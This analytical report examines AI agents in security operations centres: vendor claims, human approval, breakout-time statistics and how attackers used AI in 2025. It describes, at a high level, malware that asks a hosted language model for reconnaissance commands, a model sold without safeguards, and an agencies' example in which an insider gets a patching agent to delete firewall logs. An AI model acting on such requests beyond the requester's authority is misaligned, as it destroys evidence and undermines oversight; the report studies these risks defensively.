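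CrowdStrike's January 2026 account of its architecture is partly a plan. Most of its description of Enterprise Graph, a layer that lets agents query different data stores as if they were one, is in the future tense. The account also says that agents classify detections "in milliseconds" and calls their work "deterministic reasoning". By March, the company was reporting agent investigations that took minutes, and it used "deterministic" only for playbooks. The millisecond figure may refer to a much smaller task than a full investigation.

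On 24 March, CrowdStrike (2026) launched Agentic MDR, which adds agents to Falcon Complete. According to a CrowdStrike blog post, playbooks written by its experts handle known threats from triage to cleanup, agents speed up the investigations, and human analysts validate responses and keep authority over new or high-impact threats. The playbooks can, for example, isolate a compromised host or end a malicious process, according to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Complete* brochure.

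In its blog post's passage about playbooks, CrowdStrike reports a median time to contain of one minute. Its best speed figure may therefore reflect fixed automation more than agents that reason. That time is measured from detection rather than from the intruder's first access, and it covers only containment on endpoints.

CrowdStrike also said at the launch that investigations were up to five times faster in internal tests with NVIDIA's Nemotron models. According to a footnote, it compared the agents' average time, 8.5 minutes, with the longest human investigation in the test, 48 minutes. Comparing averages would be fairer and would show a smaller speedup.

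In September, CrowdStrike announced the parallel investigations that the clerk's case illustrates. An orchestrator calls specialist agents, which reach one verdict and either clear the alert or pass it to a person with the assembled evidence. Customers choose for each workflow whether a person has to approve the response. CrowdStrike listed the investigations as a public preview at launch and revised the announcement on 18 September to reflect changes in availability.

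The agents also share a lasting memory, and each investigation adds to it. If an analyst corrects a verdict about the clerk's VPN use, later investigations can draw on the correction. An incorrect entry would also persist. The memory's reach determines how far such an entry could spread, and CrowdStrike's documents differ on it. The press release describes the memory as reaching across "every agent, investigation, and tenant", where a tenant is usually one customer's separate space in a cloud service. The blog post says that what agents learn in a customer's environment is "unique to that organization". Neither document mentions an agent like AIDA's Adversary, which argues against the emerging verdict.

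SafeMind works before an intrusion. Its attacking model, Red Tempest, and its defending model, Blue Solano, each run inside a "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. NVIDIA (2026), which helped build the system, describes a test on a digital twin (a working copy of a network) modeled on NVIDIA's own infrastructure. The attacking harness ran separate agents for reconnaissance, assault and compromise. The defending harness monitored activity through Falcon sensors, drafted detection rules, validated them and deployed the successful ones. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told SiliconANGLE that the defending agent writes rules that "would have detected or prevented" the attack.

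Such a contest might have produced the rule that caught the clerk's login, but it can only find routes that exist in the twin. A forgotten VPN server missing from the twin stays exposed. The first product on sale is also narrower than the keynote suggested. According to CrowdStrike, SafeMind is initially available through a consulting service in which Red Tempest reviews code for vulnerabilities, while Blue Solano will become part of future products. In its launch release, CrowdStrike claims remediation six times faster than with leading models, but doesn't name those models or describe the test.

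### Splunk's agents inside the SIEM

Cisco has put its agents in the SIEM of its subsidiary Splunk, which many large organizations already use. In the spring, VentureBeat contrasted this with CrowdStrike's approach, which moves detection upstream into the pipeline. Cisco's approach lets Splunk customers keep their existing data and procedures, but the agents start work only after the SIEM has produced a "finding", Splunk's term for an alert.

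Splunk's version 8.6 has separate agents for triage and response, and others that write detection rules, build playbooks, analyze malicious scripts and turn written procedures into response plans. Splunk's documentation for version 8.7 lists a single "AI SOC analyst" in place of the triage and response agents. This agent investigates a finding before a human analyst opens it. Splunk says the agent suggests whether the finding is a true positive, a false positive, a "benign positive" (a correct alert about legitimate activity) or a case for review, and shows its searches and evidence.

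Administrators set each response action to "Automatic run" or "Approval required". In *From AI Assistance to Agentic Action*, Abhik Mitra of Splunk calls the approach "trusted delegation" and says humans still approve high-impact actions. For example, Splunk's *Run SOAR response actions using the Guided Response Agent* says the agent requests a double confirmation when an analyst asks it to disable a user. The documentation isn't entirely consistent about what the AI can do on its own. It says the AI SOC analyst "never changes any fields on your behalf", but also explains how to let it close findings it considers benign.

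The agent triages about 200 findings per customer a day, and only the first ten when one detection produces more than ten at once. It doesn't triage findings that someone adds to an investigation later. An intruder who sets off hundreds of alerts could exhaust the daily quota, leaving people to deal with the rest.

The two designs are similar despite their different labels. CrowdStrike also delivers its agent investigations through a SIEM, and both companies let customers require human approval. CrowdStrike's main advantage is that it also makes the endpoint sensor, so it controls more of the process, from recording the first event to isolating the machine. VentureBeat concluded that neither company had reconciled human approval with machine-speed response.

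### The time budget

To stop an intruder from reaching a second system, the defender has to finish four jobs in time:

detection + triage and investigation + decision + containment < breakout time

If the clerk's intruder moves at the 2025 average, the account has to be shut off by 2:43.

CrowdStrike's earlier answer to this problem was the 1-10-60 rule, which it summarized in 2018 as detecting an intrusion in under a minute, understanding it in under ten and ejecting the intruder in under an hour. The company put the average breakout time at 1 hour 58 minutes that year, so the one-hour limit left some time to spare. CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term "Zero Trust Security"* (2021) assigns the ten-minute step to a human analyst. It also says that the rule was about intruders working by hand, and that the company's software blocked ordinary malware automatically.

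Few organizations came close to meeting the rule. MSSP Alert's *Organizations Need to Address "Breakout Time" CrowdStrike Report Says* reports that organizations in CrowdStrike's 2019 survey took an average of 162 hours to detect, triage, investigate and contain an incident. The rule still became a common benchmark, and CrowdStrike says some organizations used it when negotiating contracts with managed security providers.

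A simple model shows how the value of a fast response has changed. The model assumes, purely for illustration, that an intruder is equally likely to break out in any given minute, however long the intrusion has lasted. Breakout times then follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that a response taking *t* minutes finishes before the intruder breaks out is e^(−t/m), where *m* is the average breakout time in minutes. The table applies this formula to CrowdStrike's averages for criminal groups, rounding the 2018 figure of "over nine hours" down to nine.

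| Total response time | 2018 (9 hours) | 2024 (48 minutes) | 2025 (29 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 89% | 29% | 13% |
| 10 minutes | 98% | 81% | 71% |
| 1 minute | over 99% | 98% | 97% |

On these assumptions, the share of criminal intrusions that a team responding within an hour could beat fell from about nine in ten to about one in eight. If the three periods in the rule run one after another, the total is 71 minutes and the 2025 figure drops to 9%. The rule was never enough against the fastest groups. Russian state intruders averaged just under 19 minutes in CrowdStrike's early ranking, so an hour-long response would have beaten only about 4% of their intrusions. CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) warned that even a team that met the rule might be too slow.

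Real breakout times may not fit the curve. With a 29-minute average, the curve implies that about one intrusion in 65 breaks out within 27 seconds. If CrowdStrike timed several hundred intrusions, its record of 27 seconds suggests that breakouts this fast are rarer than the curve predicts. But a few very slow intruders could be raising the average, in which case most break out in less than 29 minutes and the 71% is too high.

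The model is more useful for comparing the four jobs. If detection takes one minute, a human investigation 30, approval 15 and containment half a minute, the total is 46.5 minutes, which beats about 20% of intrusions at the 2025 average. Cutting the investigation to 8.5 minutes, the average in CrowdStrike's test, reduces the total to 25 minutes, which beats 42%. Removing the wait for approval as well reduces it to ten minutes, which beats 71%.

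AI helps less at the start and end of the process. Detection in the pipeline can trigger an alert earlier, but only for attacks that match a rule, and a command to isolate an offline laptop can't take effect until the laptop reconnects.

A faster investigation doesn't shorten the wait for approval. If the person who can approve disabling the clerk's account is asleep and takes two hours to answer, the ten-minute response becomes 130 minutes, which is faster than about 1% of intrusions. A well-prepared summary may help that person decide sooner, but only once they are awake. CrowdStrike proposes requiring approval only when the risk or the importance of the system passes a set threshold. Software could then cut off the clerk's access immediately but would still need a person's approval to act on a payroll server.

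## What other vendors, public bodies and sceptics say

Vendors, government agencies and sceptics mostly agree that software should do some of a SOC's work and that people should control some of it. They disagree about whether automation or human control should be the default, and about whether organizations should buy faster response first.

### Automate as far as possible

Palo Alto Networks, one of CrowdStrike's main competitors, argues for automation at least as forcefully. At the RSA conference, its technology chief, Lee Klarich, called for security work to move from "human-centric" to "machine- and agentic-centric workflows". According to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks CTO Lee Klarich*, he said that users of his company's SOC platform, Cortex XSIAM, were starting to see their average time to remediate an incident fall from days to "single-digit minutes". Klarich didn't say how many customers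 had seen this or separate simple incidents from serious ones. Such an average can fall sharply when software closes the easy cases at once, even if a few hard ones take as long as before.

Klarich's better argument is about coverage. Attackers often get in through a tiny gap, such as one account that nobody locked down properly. A company with 200,000 employees has far too many accounts for people to check, and they need rechecking as staff and settings change. AI could do that continuously. But this supports automated checking more than automated response, because once software finds a gap, the repair can usually wait until someone approves it.

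Quinn (2026), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, a post on Palo Alto Networks' blog, describes "a real-time war of machine against machine". She reports that attackers stole data within the first hour in about 20% of the breaches observed by Unit 42, the company's threat research group, and argues that governance by committee is too slow to keep up. Despite her title, Quinn wants people to remain accountable and security teams to decide how much authority the software gets. In its pitch for an "autonomous SOC" (security operations centre), the company also keeps "human oversight for sensitive actions" (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). It therefore wants automation as the default, with people handling the exceptions.

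Palo Alto Networks, like CrowdStrike, profits from the argument for AI-powered defense. Its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, told CNBC that nothing that companies deployed seven or ten years ago was ready for "AI at machine speed". He said this on the day his company beat earnings estimates and issued a strong forecast, according to OODA Loop's *Palo Alto CEO says $1 trillion of cybersecurity infrastructure isn’t ready*.

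The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, also wants autonomous defense, though it has no such products to sell. In July it published plans for Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents for government networks and critical infrastructure. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, "red" agents would probe systems for weaknesses while "blue" agents defended them in real time, much as in CrowdStrike's SafeMind. The organizations that own the systems would stay in control. The NCSC gave no timeline, and it acknowledges that one of the six core functions Cyber Shield needs, fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities, doesn't exist yet. The plan is good evidence that people outside the industry take machine-speed attacks seriously, but it isn't evidence that the defense works.

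### Keep people in charge of consequential actions

IBM runs security operations centers (SOCs) for other companies and has deployed its own orchestration software alongside CrowdStrike's products for more than 100 clients. In SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and IBM bet on the agentic SOC* (2026), IBM's Mark Hughes says "digital workers" have completely taken over much of the work of Layer 1 analysts, who make the first pass through alerts, and even of Layer 2 analysts, who investigate what remains. Clients ask about missing steps from the old process and learn that those steps no longer exist.

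In the same interview, Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, added that there has to be "a human somewhere in the loop" and a fail-safe switch that shuts down all the agents. Neither man said how often the digital workers are wrong, and SiliconANGLE, a paid media partner of the conference, reported no figures of its own. "Somewhere in the loop" could mean that a person approves each action or only reads a weekly summary. The switch can stop further mistakes but can't undo earlier ones, and a company that uses it during an attack needs people who can take over the work.

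Government agencies are stricter. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced guidance it wrote with the US National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organizations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this would rule out most of an agentic SOC, where agents read logs from the whole company and may be able to disable accounts.

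The agencies explain their caution with the example of a company that lets an agent install security patches and gives it wide access to files. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider has no authority over those logs. An intruder could try the same trick on a SOC agent to destroy evidence. The agencies therefore want a person to review any request to delete logs. They also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

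The Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies later gave security teams more specific advice. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), they recommend requiring human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible".

The two rules seem to conflict in the case of the accounts clerk's stolen password, because disabling the clerk's account changes the state of a system but is also narrow and easy to reverse. They are compatible if a person can approve the action in advance, for example by signing off a playbook that disables ordinary accounts under stated conditions. The agencies seem to have something like this in mind, since they suggest that AI could run several playbooks at once "at machine speed" during a surge of incidents while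 people still make the high-impact decisions. For uncertain cases, they want AI to propose a response and a person to review it. This is close to CrowdStrike's proposal to require approval only above a threshold of risk, so in practice they disagree about where to set the threshold.

The Hugging Face intrusion barely changed this advice. In a statement on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said AI agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It still advised organizations to start with lower-risk uses and give agents more autonomy only as confidence grew.

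Human approval can also become a formality. In *Securing the age of AI*, Powell's interview for the British computing society BCS, an NCSC technical director identified only as Kate says that clicking "approve" without understanding is no real safeguard. She compares it to ignoring terms and conditions. She also thinks automated responses will be essential where attacks move faster than people can react, provided the systems have tight limits. Together, her remarks are a stronger case for automation than the vendors make, because a person who approves everything slows the defender down and adds no protection.

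Austin Murphy, who runs CrowdStrike's managed service, Falcon Complete, said at Fal.Con that people both take part in the agents' decisions ("in the loop") and oversee what the agents do ("on the loop"). Underhill reports that the company samples the agents' decisions and checks whether a principal-level analyst would have made the same ones. CrowdStrike handles more than 100,000 alerts a week, so even one minute of human review for each would occupy about 42 people full time. Sampling is a sensible way to handle that volume and should reveal common errors, but it is much less likely to catch a rare one, such as a single real intrusion that the agents dismissed.

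### Fix the basics first

Patching, phishing-resistant login, minimal permissions and segmentation don't depend on a defender's reaction time. If the clerk's VPN had required a hardware key, the stolen password alone wouldn't have let the intruder in, and no one would have had to respond at 2:14 a.m.

Kate told Powell that the most effective defense is still "doing the basics well". She said that attackers mainly use AI to move faster, not to make their attacks more sophisticated, and that many AI-linked attacks exploit flaws that should never have existed. Some attacks are even clumsier than before. Defenders quickly caught several recent supply-chain attacks because the attackers lacked expertise. They believed these attacks were "vibe coded", meaning that AI had written the code. The Hugging Face intrusion fits this account less well, because the AI agents exploited a previously unknown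 flaw, which no one could have patched. Minimal permissions and segmentation can still limit what an intruder does after exploiting such a flaw.

New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC-NZ, takes the same view. Its *Frontier AI* says "the best line of defence remains effective security controls", even as AI models find more vulnerabilities. *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), the agency's web page introducing the joint advice on AI, adds that strong fundamentals "remain most important".

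Zaitsev's remark that defenders have known what to do for as long as fifteen years supports this position, but if organizations haven't followed the advice in all that time, repeating it may not achieve much. Some have good reasons for not following it, such as power companies and hospitals, which run industrial equipment that its makers never designed with security in mind and that is slow and expensive to replace.

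The volume of work is also growing. Meyers said at Fal.Con that the industry identified roughly 7,400 vulnerabilities in June 2026, or nearly 250 a day, and called the traditional 30-day patching cycle obsolete. No organization runs all the affected software, but each still has to work out which flaws matter to it. The NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", in which new vulnerabilities appear faster than most organizations can fix them.

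Those who put the basics first increasingly need automation too. The four agencies list more automation among the fundamentals, along with prompt patching and a smaller attack surface. According to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*, the NCSC advised patching rapidly, relying less on old systems, adopting products with security designed in, and using AI to find vulnerabilities and contain incidents, alongside Cyber Shield.

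The remaining disagreement is about what to spend money on first. A company whose VPN still accepts a password alone would probably gain more from requiring a second factor than from buying an agent to investigate the resulting intrusions. CrowdStrike recommends both, but it has more reason to advertise the agent.

### Does AI favor attackers or defenders?

Google and CNAS disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Much depends on who finds a weakness first and how quickly defenders can fix it.

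Software makers have a head start over attackers because they own the source code and sometimes get new AI models early. Anthropic let Palo Alto Networks and other companies test its Claude Mythos model before a wider release. Quinn says that, using Mythos and two other models, Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 catalogued vulnerabilities in one month, covering 75 separate issues. It typically discloses fewer than five catalogued vulnerabilities a month.

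But a fix protects customers only once they install it, and attackers can use a published fix to work out where the flaw is. The four agencies similarly write that identifying vulnerabilities "does not, on its own, strengthen security". AI that only finds flaws could therefore make the defender's dilemma worse, at least until defenders can test and install fixes about as fast as AI finds the flaws.

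The NCSC's warnings have grown more urgent. In its forecast of AI threats up to 2027, the NCSC judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely by then and expected skilled people to stay involved. The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 contradicted that judgment. The NCSC also warned in the forecast that AI would make attackers harder to identify and track unless defenders developed effective AI assistance of their own, which supports CrowdStrike's main claim. By the time it announced Cyber Shield, the NCSC was warning of a growing "risk of advantage shifting towards the attacker".

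The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best models can now carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks by themselves, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. Because the networks were vulnerable, the result doesn't show how the same models would do against a well-defended one. The length of the operations the models can complete reliably doubles about every five months. The NCSC official Chichester responded that "attackers aren't omnipotent" and told defenders to look for ways to benefit from the change. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the institute and the NCSC propose measures that include using AI to harden systems and improve threat detection.

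Klarich's view is more cautious than his company's marketing. He told CRN that he was "still optimistic" that AI would help defenders more than attackers, but that the outcome was uncertain because the first wave of AI had brought more and faster attacks. In his view, attackers benefit immediately by scaling up what they already do, while defenders benefit only after they reorganize their work, which takes years.

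The balance also differs between organizations. Kate thinks the biggest emerging risk is a "digital divide" between those that can adopt AI for defense and those that can't. A software company with its own security researchers may come out ahead while a hospital with old equipment and a small IT team falls behind. CrowdStrike's customers are presumably more like the software company than most organizations are, so their experience may make the balance look better than it is elsewhere.

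### More tools and fewer skills

Etay Maor, who heads threat intelligence at Cato Networks, told VentureBeat at the RSA conference that "the number one threat is security complexity". He said companies were buying separate products for each AI problem and so "creating the next wave of security complexity". Every new tool needs permissions, updates, connections to other tools and someone who understands it, and a mistake in any of these can let an intruder in. Cato sells a combined networking and security platform, so it gains if customers want fewer separate products.

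The six agencies share his concern. They warn that each tool, data source and memory store connected to an AI agent gives attackers another target, and that one agent's error can spread to the agents that rely on it.

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks reply that customers should buy more from a single supplier. CrowdStrike promises "reduced complexity" from a platform that needs only one program on each computer. According to CTech, Arora said a company can't respond quickly with "70 different vendors" whose data, logs and interfaces all differ. Klarich doesn't expect any large company to get down to three suppliers, but he says such a company can't manage a hundred.

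This is a fair answer to the problem of having too many products, since investigations go faster when login and endpoint records share a format. It doesn't address the worry about the agents themselves, because a system of several agents passing findings to one another is complex even if they all come from CrowdStrike. Relying on one supplier also carries risk. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers. The four agencies also advise buyers to ask whether they could keep their detections and workflows if they changed vendors.

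Other critics worry about what happens to analysts. Swimlane, which sells security automation, surveyed SOC staff, and several publications reported the results in October. Zorz (2026), in *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder to get*, reports that most respondents found their work more satisfying with AI, including those who thought it was holding back their skills. Geller (2026), in *SOC staffers generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain*, adds that AI is likely to eliminate some entry-level roles while giving staff chances to learn more strategic skills. The survey measures how people feel about their skills rather than how well they investigate, but it suggests that managers shouldn't assume no one is losing ability just because staff are content.

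Kjoelen (2026), in *The AI Shortcut Cybersecurity Leaders Should Avoid*, argues that analysts need hands-on training alongside automation to develop sound judgment. Hughes says digital workers have taken over entry-level work, but many senior analysts learned to recognize an intrusion by doing that work. This matters particularly to CrowdStrike because it trained its triage agent on human analysts' decisions and still uses senior analysts as the standard for its samples. If few junior analysts do triage now, in ten years it may be hard to find people who can check the agents.

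Murphy replied that AI could make junior analysts productive sooner. For example, an analyst who doesn't know how to write a YARA rule, a pattern for recognizing malware, could have a language model write it. He also said that analysts still need foundational knowledge. Without it, the analyst in his example couldn't read the rule to tell whether it would miss the malware or flag many harmless files.

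SOCs are already short of people. *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in June that staffing was the top challenge for SOCs in a SANS Institute study. AI use was widespread, but few had built it into defined workflows. The research firm Gartner expects 70% of SOCs to pilot AI agents but only 15% to see results, according to Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026), a sponsored article by a product manager at the security company Prophet Security. Both suggest that buying an agent is easier than making it useful. They also give less reason to fear that SOCs will soon lose their skills, since most don't yet rely on AI enough for that.

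### Where the positions part

A simple comparison shows which facts would settle much of the dispute. Suppose that software wants to disable an account and that a person asked for approval would always decide correctly, but slowly. Acting without approval is better on average if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *p* is the probability that the intrusion is real, *D* is the extra damage the intruder would do during the wait, and *C* is the cost of acting by mistake. If the software is right nine times in ten, it should act alone whenever *D* is more than a ninth of *C*. If it is right only half the time, *D* has to be larger than *C*.

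*D* depends on how much of the problem is speed. CrowdStrike's 29-minute average suggests that waiting is often harmful. Quinn's figure implies that attackers take no data in the first hour of about four in five breaches, so a slower response might still prevent the theft. Organizations that fix the basics first are trying to reduce *D* in advance by giving each account less access.

*p* depends on how accurate the AI is on a customer's own network, where the data is messier than in a demonstration. The four agencies tell buyers not to accept "vendor claims, demonstrations and limited testing" as proof and to ask instead for figures from operational use, including false positives and false negatives.

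*C* varies most from one action to the next. Locking out the accounts clerk overnight does almost no harm, while wrongly shutting down a hospital's records system could harm patients. The same company might therefore be right to automate the first and require a person to decide on the second, even with the same AI and the same intruder.

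## How much faster attacks have become, and how much of it is due to AI

An intruder who moves faster can do more damage while defenders wait. CrowdStrike's main evidence that intruders have become faster is a chart of criminal groups' average breakout time, which fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025.

CrowdStrike calls the latest fall in breakout time, from 48 to 29 minutes, "a 65% increase in speed". That is correct, since 48 divided by 29 is about 1.65, but the time itself fell by 40%. CrowdStrike also reports that breakout time has fallen by roughly 70% since 2021, and that percentage does refer to time. Of the 69-minute fall since 2021, 50 minutes came by 2024, but a reader who compares the two percentages could conclude that nearly all of it came in 2025.

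### Breakout times since 2017

CrowdStrike's published averages rose and then fell before the chart begins. The first, for 2017, was 1 hour 58 minutes. In 2018 the average for all attackers rose to 4 hours 37 minutes, according to TechTarget. SC Media reported that this was likely because CrowdStrike was seeing more slow attackers and more organizations had good endpoint security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020* gives about nine hours for 2019 and 4 hours 28 minutes for 2020, but doesn't specify which groups these averages cover.

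| Year | Average breakout time | Attackers included |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 hour 58 minutes | apparently all |
| 2018 | 4 hours 37 minutes | all |
| 2018 | over 9 hours | criminal groups |
| 2019 | about 9 hours | unclear |
| 2020 | 4 hours 28 minutes | unclear |
| 2021 | 98 minutes | criminal groups |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | criminal groups |

If the figures for 2019 and 2020 cover only criminals, criminals' average breakout time stayed at about nine hours for two years, halved in 2020 and fell by another 63% in 2021. If they cover all intruders, the average rose for two years before it halved. Either way, the fall in 2020 was proportionally larger than the one in 2025 and came two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Tom Etheridge of CrowdStrike told Infosecurity Magazine at the time that intruders were benefiting from outdated antivirus software, overworked security staff and ready-made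 malware for the various stages of an attack.

Attackers can also be very fast without AI. Russian state groups averaged 19 minutes in 2018, ten minutes less than criminals averaged in 2025.

Between 2021 and 2024 the average fell by about 21% a year. At that rate it would have reached 38 minutes in 2025, nine minutes more than the actual figure. Roughly half of that year's 19-minute fall therefore looks like a continuation of the trend. AI could account for the rest, and it may also have contributed to the trend in 2023 and 2024, when attackers already had chatbots. But with only five yearly figures, the nine-minute difference could also be chance.

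Vishing, or phishing by telephone, may also have made attacks faster. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), intrusions that probably began this way rose 134% from 2024 to 2025. An impostor who persuades a help desk to reset a password gets a working account at once and may need less time to get further into the victim's systems.

CrowdStrike could test whether AI is making attacks faster by publishing separate breakout times for criminal groups that use AI and those that don't. It hasn't done so in either of its 2026 reports.

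### What the average leaves out

The average covers only financially motivated intrusions in which the intruder spread to other systems. In 2019 CrowdStrike explained that it used cases where it had detected this lateral movement and attributed the intrusion to a category of attacker. It doesn't say in the 2026 report whether it still follows this rule or how many intrusions it timed.

Average breakout time leaves out intruders who never spread, so faster defense can make attackers look faster. Suppose one intruder spreads after ten minutes and another would spread after an hour, for an average of 35 minutes. If the second victim's SOC expels its intruder after half an hour, that case has no breakout time and the average drops to ten minutes. Some of the decline since 2021 may therefore reflect defenders catching the slower intruders.

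The average can also fall when the mix of attacking groups changes. If fast groups always took ten minutes and slow groups always took 100, and the fast groups' share of intrusions rose from 58% to 79%, the average would fall from 48 minutes to 29 without any group becoming faster. The mix did change in 2025, when Punk Spider's intrusions more than doubled. CrowdStrike acknowledged in 2019 that breakout times can also vary widely with the quality of the victim's defenses, because an intruder spreads more easily through a badly protected network.

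For a defender, the distribution of breakout times matters more than the average. Nine breakouts of ten minutes and one of 200 minutes average 29 minutes, but a team that always contains an intruder in 20 minutes would be too late in nine of those ten cases. CrowdStrike could make the distribution clearer by publishing the median, or the share of intruders who spread within ten minutes.

The 27-second record shows that an intruder can sometimes break out before a person has time to read an alert and respond, but it doesn't show how often this happens. As CrowdStrike times more intrusions, it becomes more likely to find an extremely fast one, even if attackers in general haven't changed. CrowdStrike gives no timeline for the case and no evidence that this intruder used AI, though its press release mentions the record in a sentence that begins "As AI accelerated attacks". Someone with an administrator's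 password and a script written in advance might be just as fast.

Other companies and agencies time different parts of an intrusion. Quinn's one-hour figure from Unit 42 and the FBI's two-hour figure for Akira are both about data theft. Both are consistent with an average breakout time of 29 minutes, because ransomware groups usually spread through a network before they steal data. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone notices. Dwell time can be long even when breakout is fast, and it depends as much on the defender as on the attacker.

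None of these figures can confirm the 29 minutes. CrowdStrike conceded in its 2019 report, quoted in Dark Reading's *Russia*, that researchers with other data "may arrive at different measurements for breakout time". The trend toward faster attacks is easier to believe than the exact number, so a company planning its response should treat 29 minutes as a rough guide.

### What the 89% counts

CrowdStrike's other headline figure is an 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries. It counts attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not they used it in those attacks. For example, an Akira operator who logs in with a stolen password and spreads with AnyDesk may use no AI, but the intrusion can still count because Punk Spider, the group behind Akira, has used AI elsewhere.

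A chart in the February report suggests that CrowdStrike did count this way. The chart, which is about AI threats, shows the growth in incidents from 2024 to 2025 for four groups. If the names and numbers are matched in order, incidents rose by 109% for Famous Chollima, 134% for Punk Spider, 16% for Fancy Bear and 88% for Renaissance Spider. Eight pages later, CrowdStrike reports that Punk Spider's total observed intrusions also rose by 134%, to 198, which implies about 85 the year before. It also says that Famous Chollima's overall activity doubled, which fits the 109%.

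The most likely explanation is that the chart shows the growth of each group's total activity, and that the 89% combines those totals. This is an inference, since CrowdStrike doesn't publish the calculation. The match could be a coincidence, and 134% is also the growth in vishing. But if CrowdStrike had counted only the intrusions in which it found AI, it would be surprising for those intrusions to grow at exactly the same rate as all the others.

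Even a correct count of these groups' attacks would be weak evidence that AI made them more active. Analysts usually learn that a group uses AI by finding a generated script or similar evidence in one of its intrusions, and they have far more chances to find such evidence in 198 intrusions than in ten. Groups that had a busy year are therefore more likely to be on the list, whether or not AI made them busy.

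Attacks by AI-enabled groups could also rise just because more groups adopted AI, if CrowdStrike didn't compare the same groups in both years. Suppose ten groups each carry out ten attacks a year, and the number using AI goes from one to two. If each year's count includes only the groups using AI that year, attacks by AI-enabled groups double from ten to 20, while the total stays at 100. CrowdStrike writes that most groups that adopted AI increased their attacks, so adoption alone can't explain the whole rise. But CrowdStrike doesn't give a growth rate for groups without AI to compare them with.

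AI probably did help Famous Chollima, a North Korean group whose members get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. The group generates faces and backgrounds for invented applicants, manages many accounts with AI messaging tools, and uses coding assistants to do the work its members were hired for. One person can presumably hold more jobs this way. But employers give these workers a laptop and an account, so the scheme doesn't depend on a fast breakout.

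Famous Chollima and Fancy Bear are state groups, so neither contributes to the 29-minute average for criminals. The 89% and 29-minute figures therefore describe partly different attackers, and citing them together doesn't show that the first caused the second.

### How attackers used AI in 2025

CrowdStrike's analysts found that AI mostly improved familiar techniques, and they expected moderately resourced groups such as Punk Spider to benefit most. Punk Spider used scripts written by Gemini to extract passwords from the databases of a backup program. The group also used scripts, probably written by DeepSeek's model, to stop database services and destroy evidence. Such scripts can save an intruder the time needed to write or find them, which could shorten an intrusion. The analysts described the improvement as significant in places but didn't estimate how much time it saved.

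LAMEHUG, the malware that Fancy Bear used against Ukrainian government bodies, relied on a model more directly. The group sent it by email in mid-2025. Once running, the malware contacted Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face's online service. It sent the model a fixed request for commands to list the computer's hardware, programs and network details, and a second request for commands to copy documents from the user's folders. The malware collected the results and sent them to the attackers.

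An ordinary program could have contained those commands from the start. The group also set the model to give predictable answers, so it made little use of a model's ability to adapt to what it finds. Leaving the commands out of the file may have helped the group evade antivirus software that looks for known commands there. CrowdStrike's analysts saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness and judged that the group was experimenting.

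Sometimes AI made the attackers' work worse. Two kinds of ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, share encryption flaws that the analysts traced to templates from WormGPT, a model without the usual safeguards. Less skilled criminals often couldn't recognize such mistakes in a model's output. The analysts knew of some operations in which AI agents had worked with little human oversight, but wrote that attackers hadn't adopted the method at scale. Agents therefore probably don't explain much of the fall in breakout time in 2025.

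### Three intrusions and three kinds of delay

Three cases from the February report show when a faster response would have helped. CrowdStrike chose them to illustrate its themes, so they can't show how common each kind of intrusion is.

Speed mattered most in Chatty Spider's attack on the law firm. The copying began four minutes after the employee granted access and continued for another 82 minutes, so a defender who missed the start could still have saved most of the data. If the files left at a steady rate, cutting the intruder off ten minutes after access was granted would have limited the loss to about 7% of what was copied. Waiting an hour would have raised it to about two-thirds.

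This is a good argument for fast containment, especially because Chatty Spider's intrusions often last less than an hour. But CrowdStrike doesn't mention the attacker using AI, and a person could have carried out every step.

Scattered Spider's three-hour intrusion left defenders more time to respond. The group spent the first 15 minutes reading network documents and the next 75 collecting information about users and finding the password for the virtual-machine system. It spent the last 90 minutes preparing its own virtual machine and copying the database of accounts through it.

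A SOC that needed an hour to respond could have stopped this attack before the database was gone, if it had known about the intrusion soon after it began. That was difficult because the intruders touched only one monitored computer. An AI agent might have linked the traces they left elsewhere sooner than an analyst would, but only if the company collected those records. Missing telemetry is therefore a bigger problem here than slow analysis.

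Cozy Bear was the slowest, taking a month to get from its first message to lasting access at an American nongovernmental organization. After the first login, one employee became suspicious and asked the supposed acquaintance to confirm their identity by email. The group later replied from the real acquaintance's email account, which it had also taken over.

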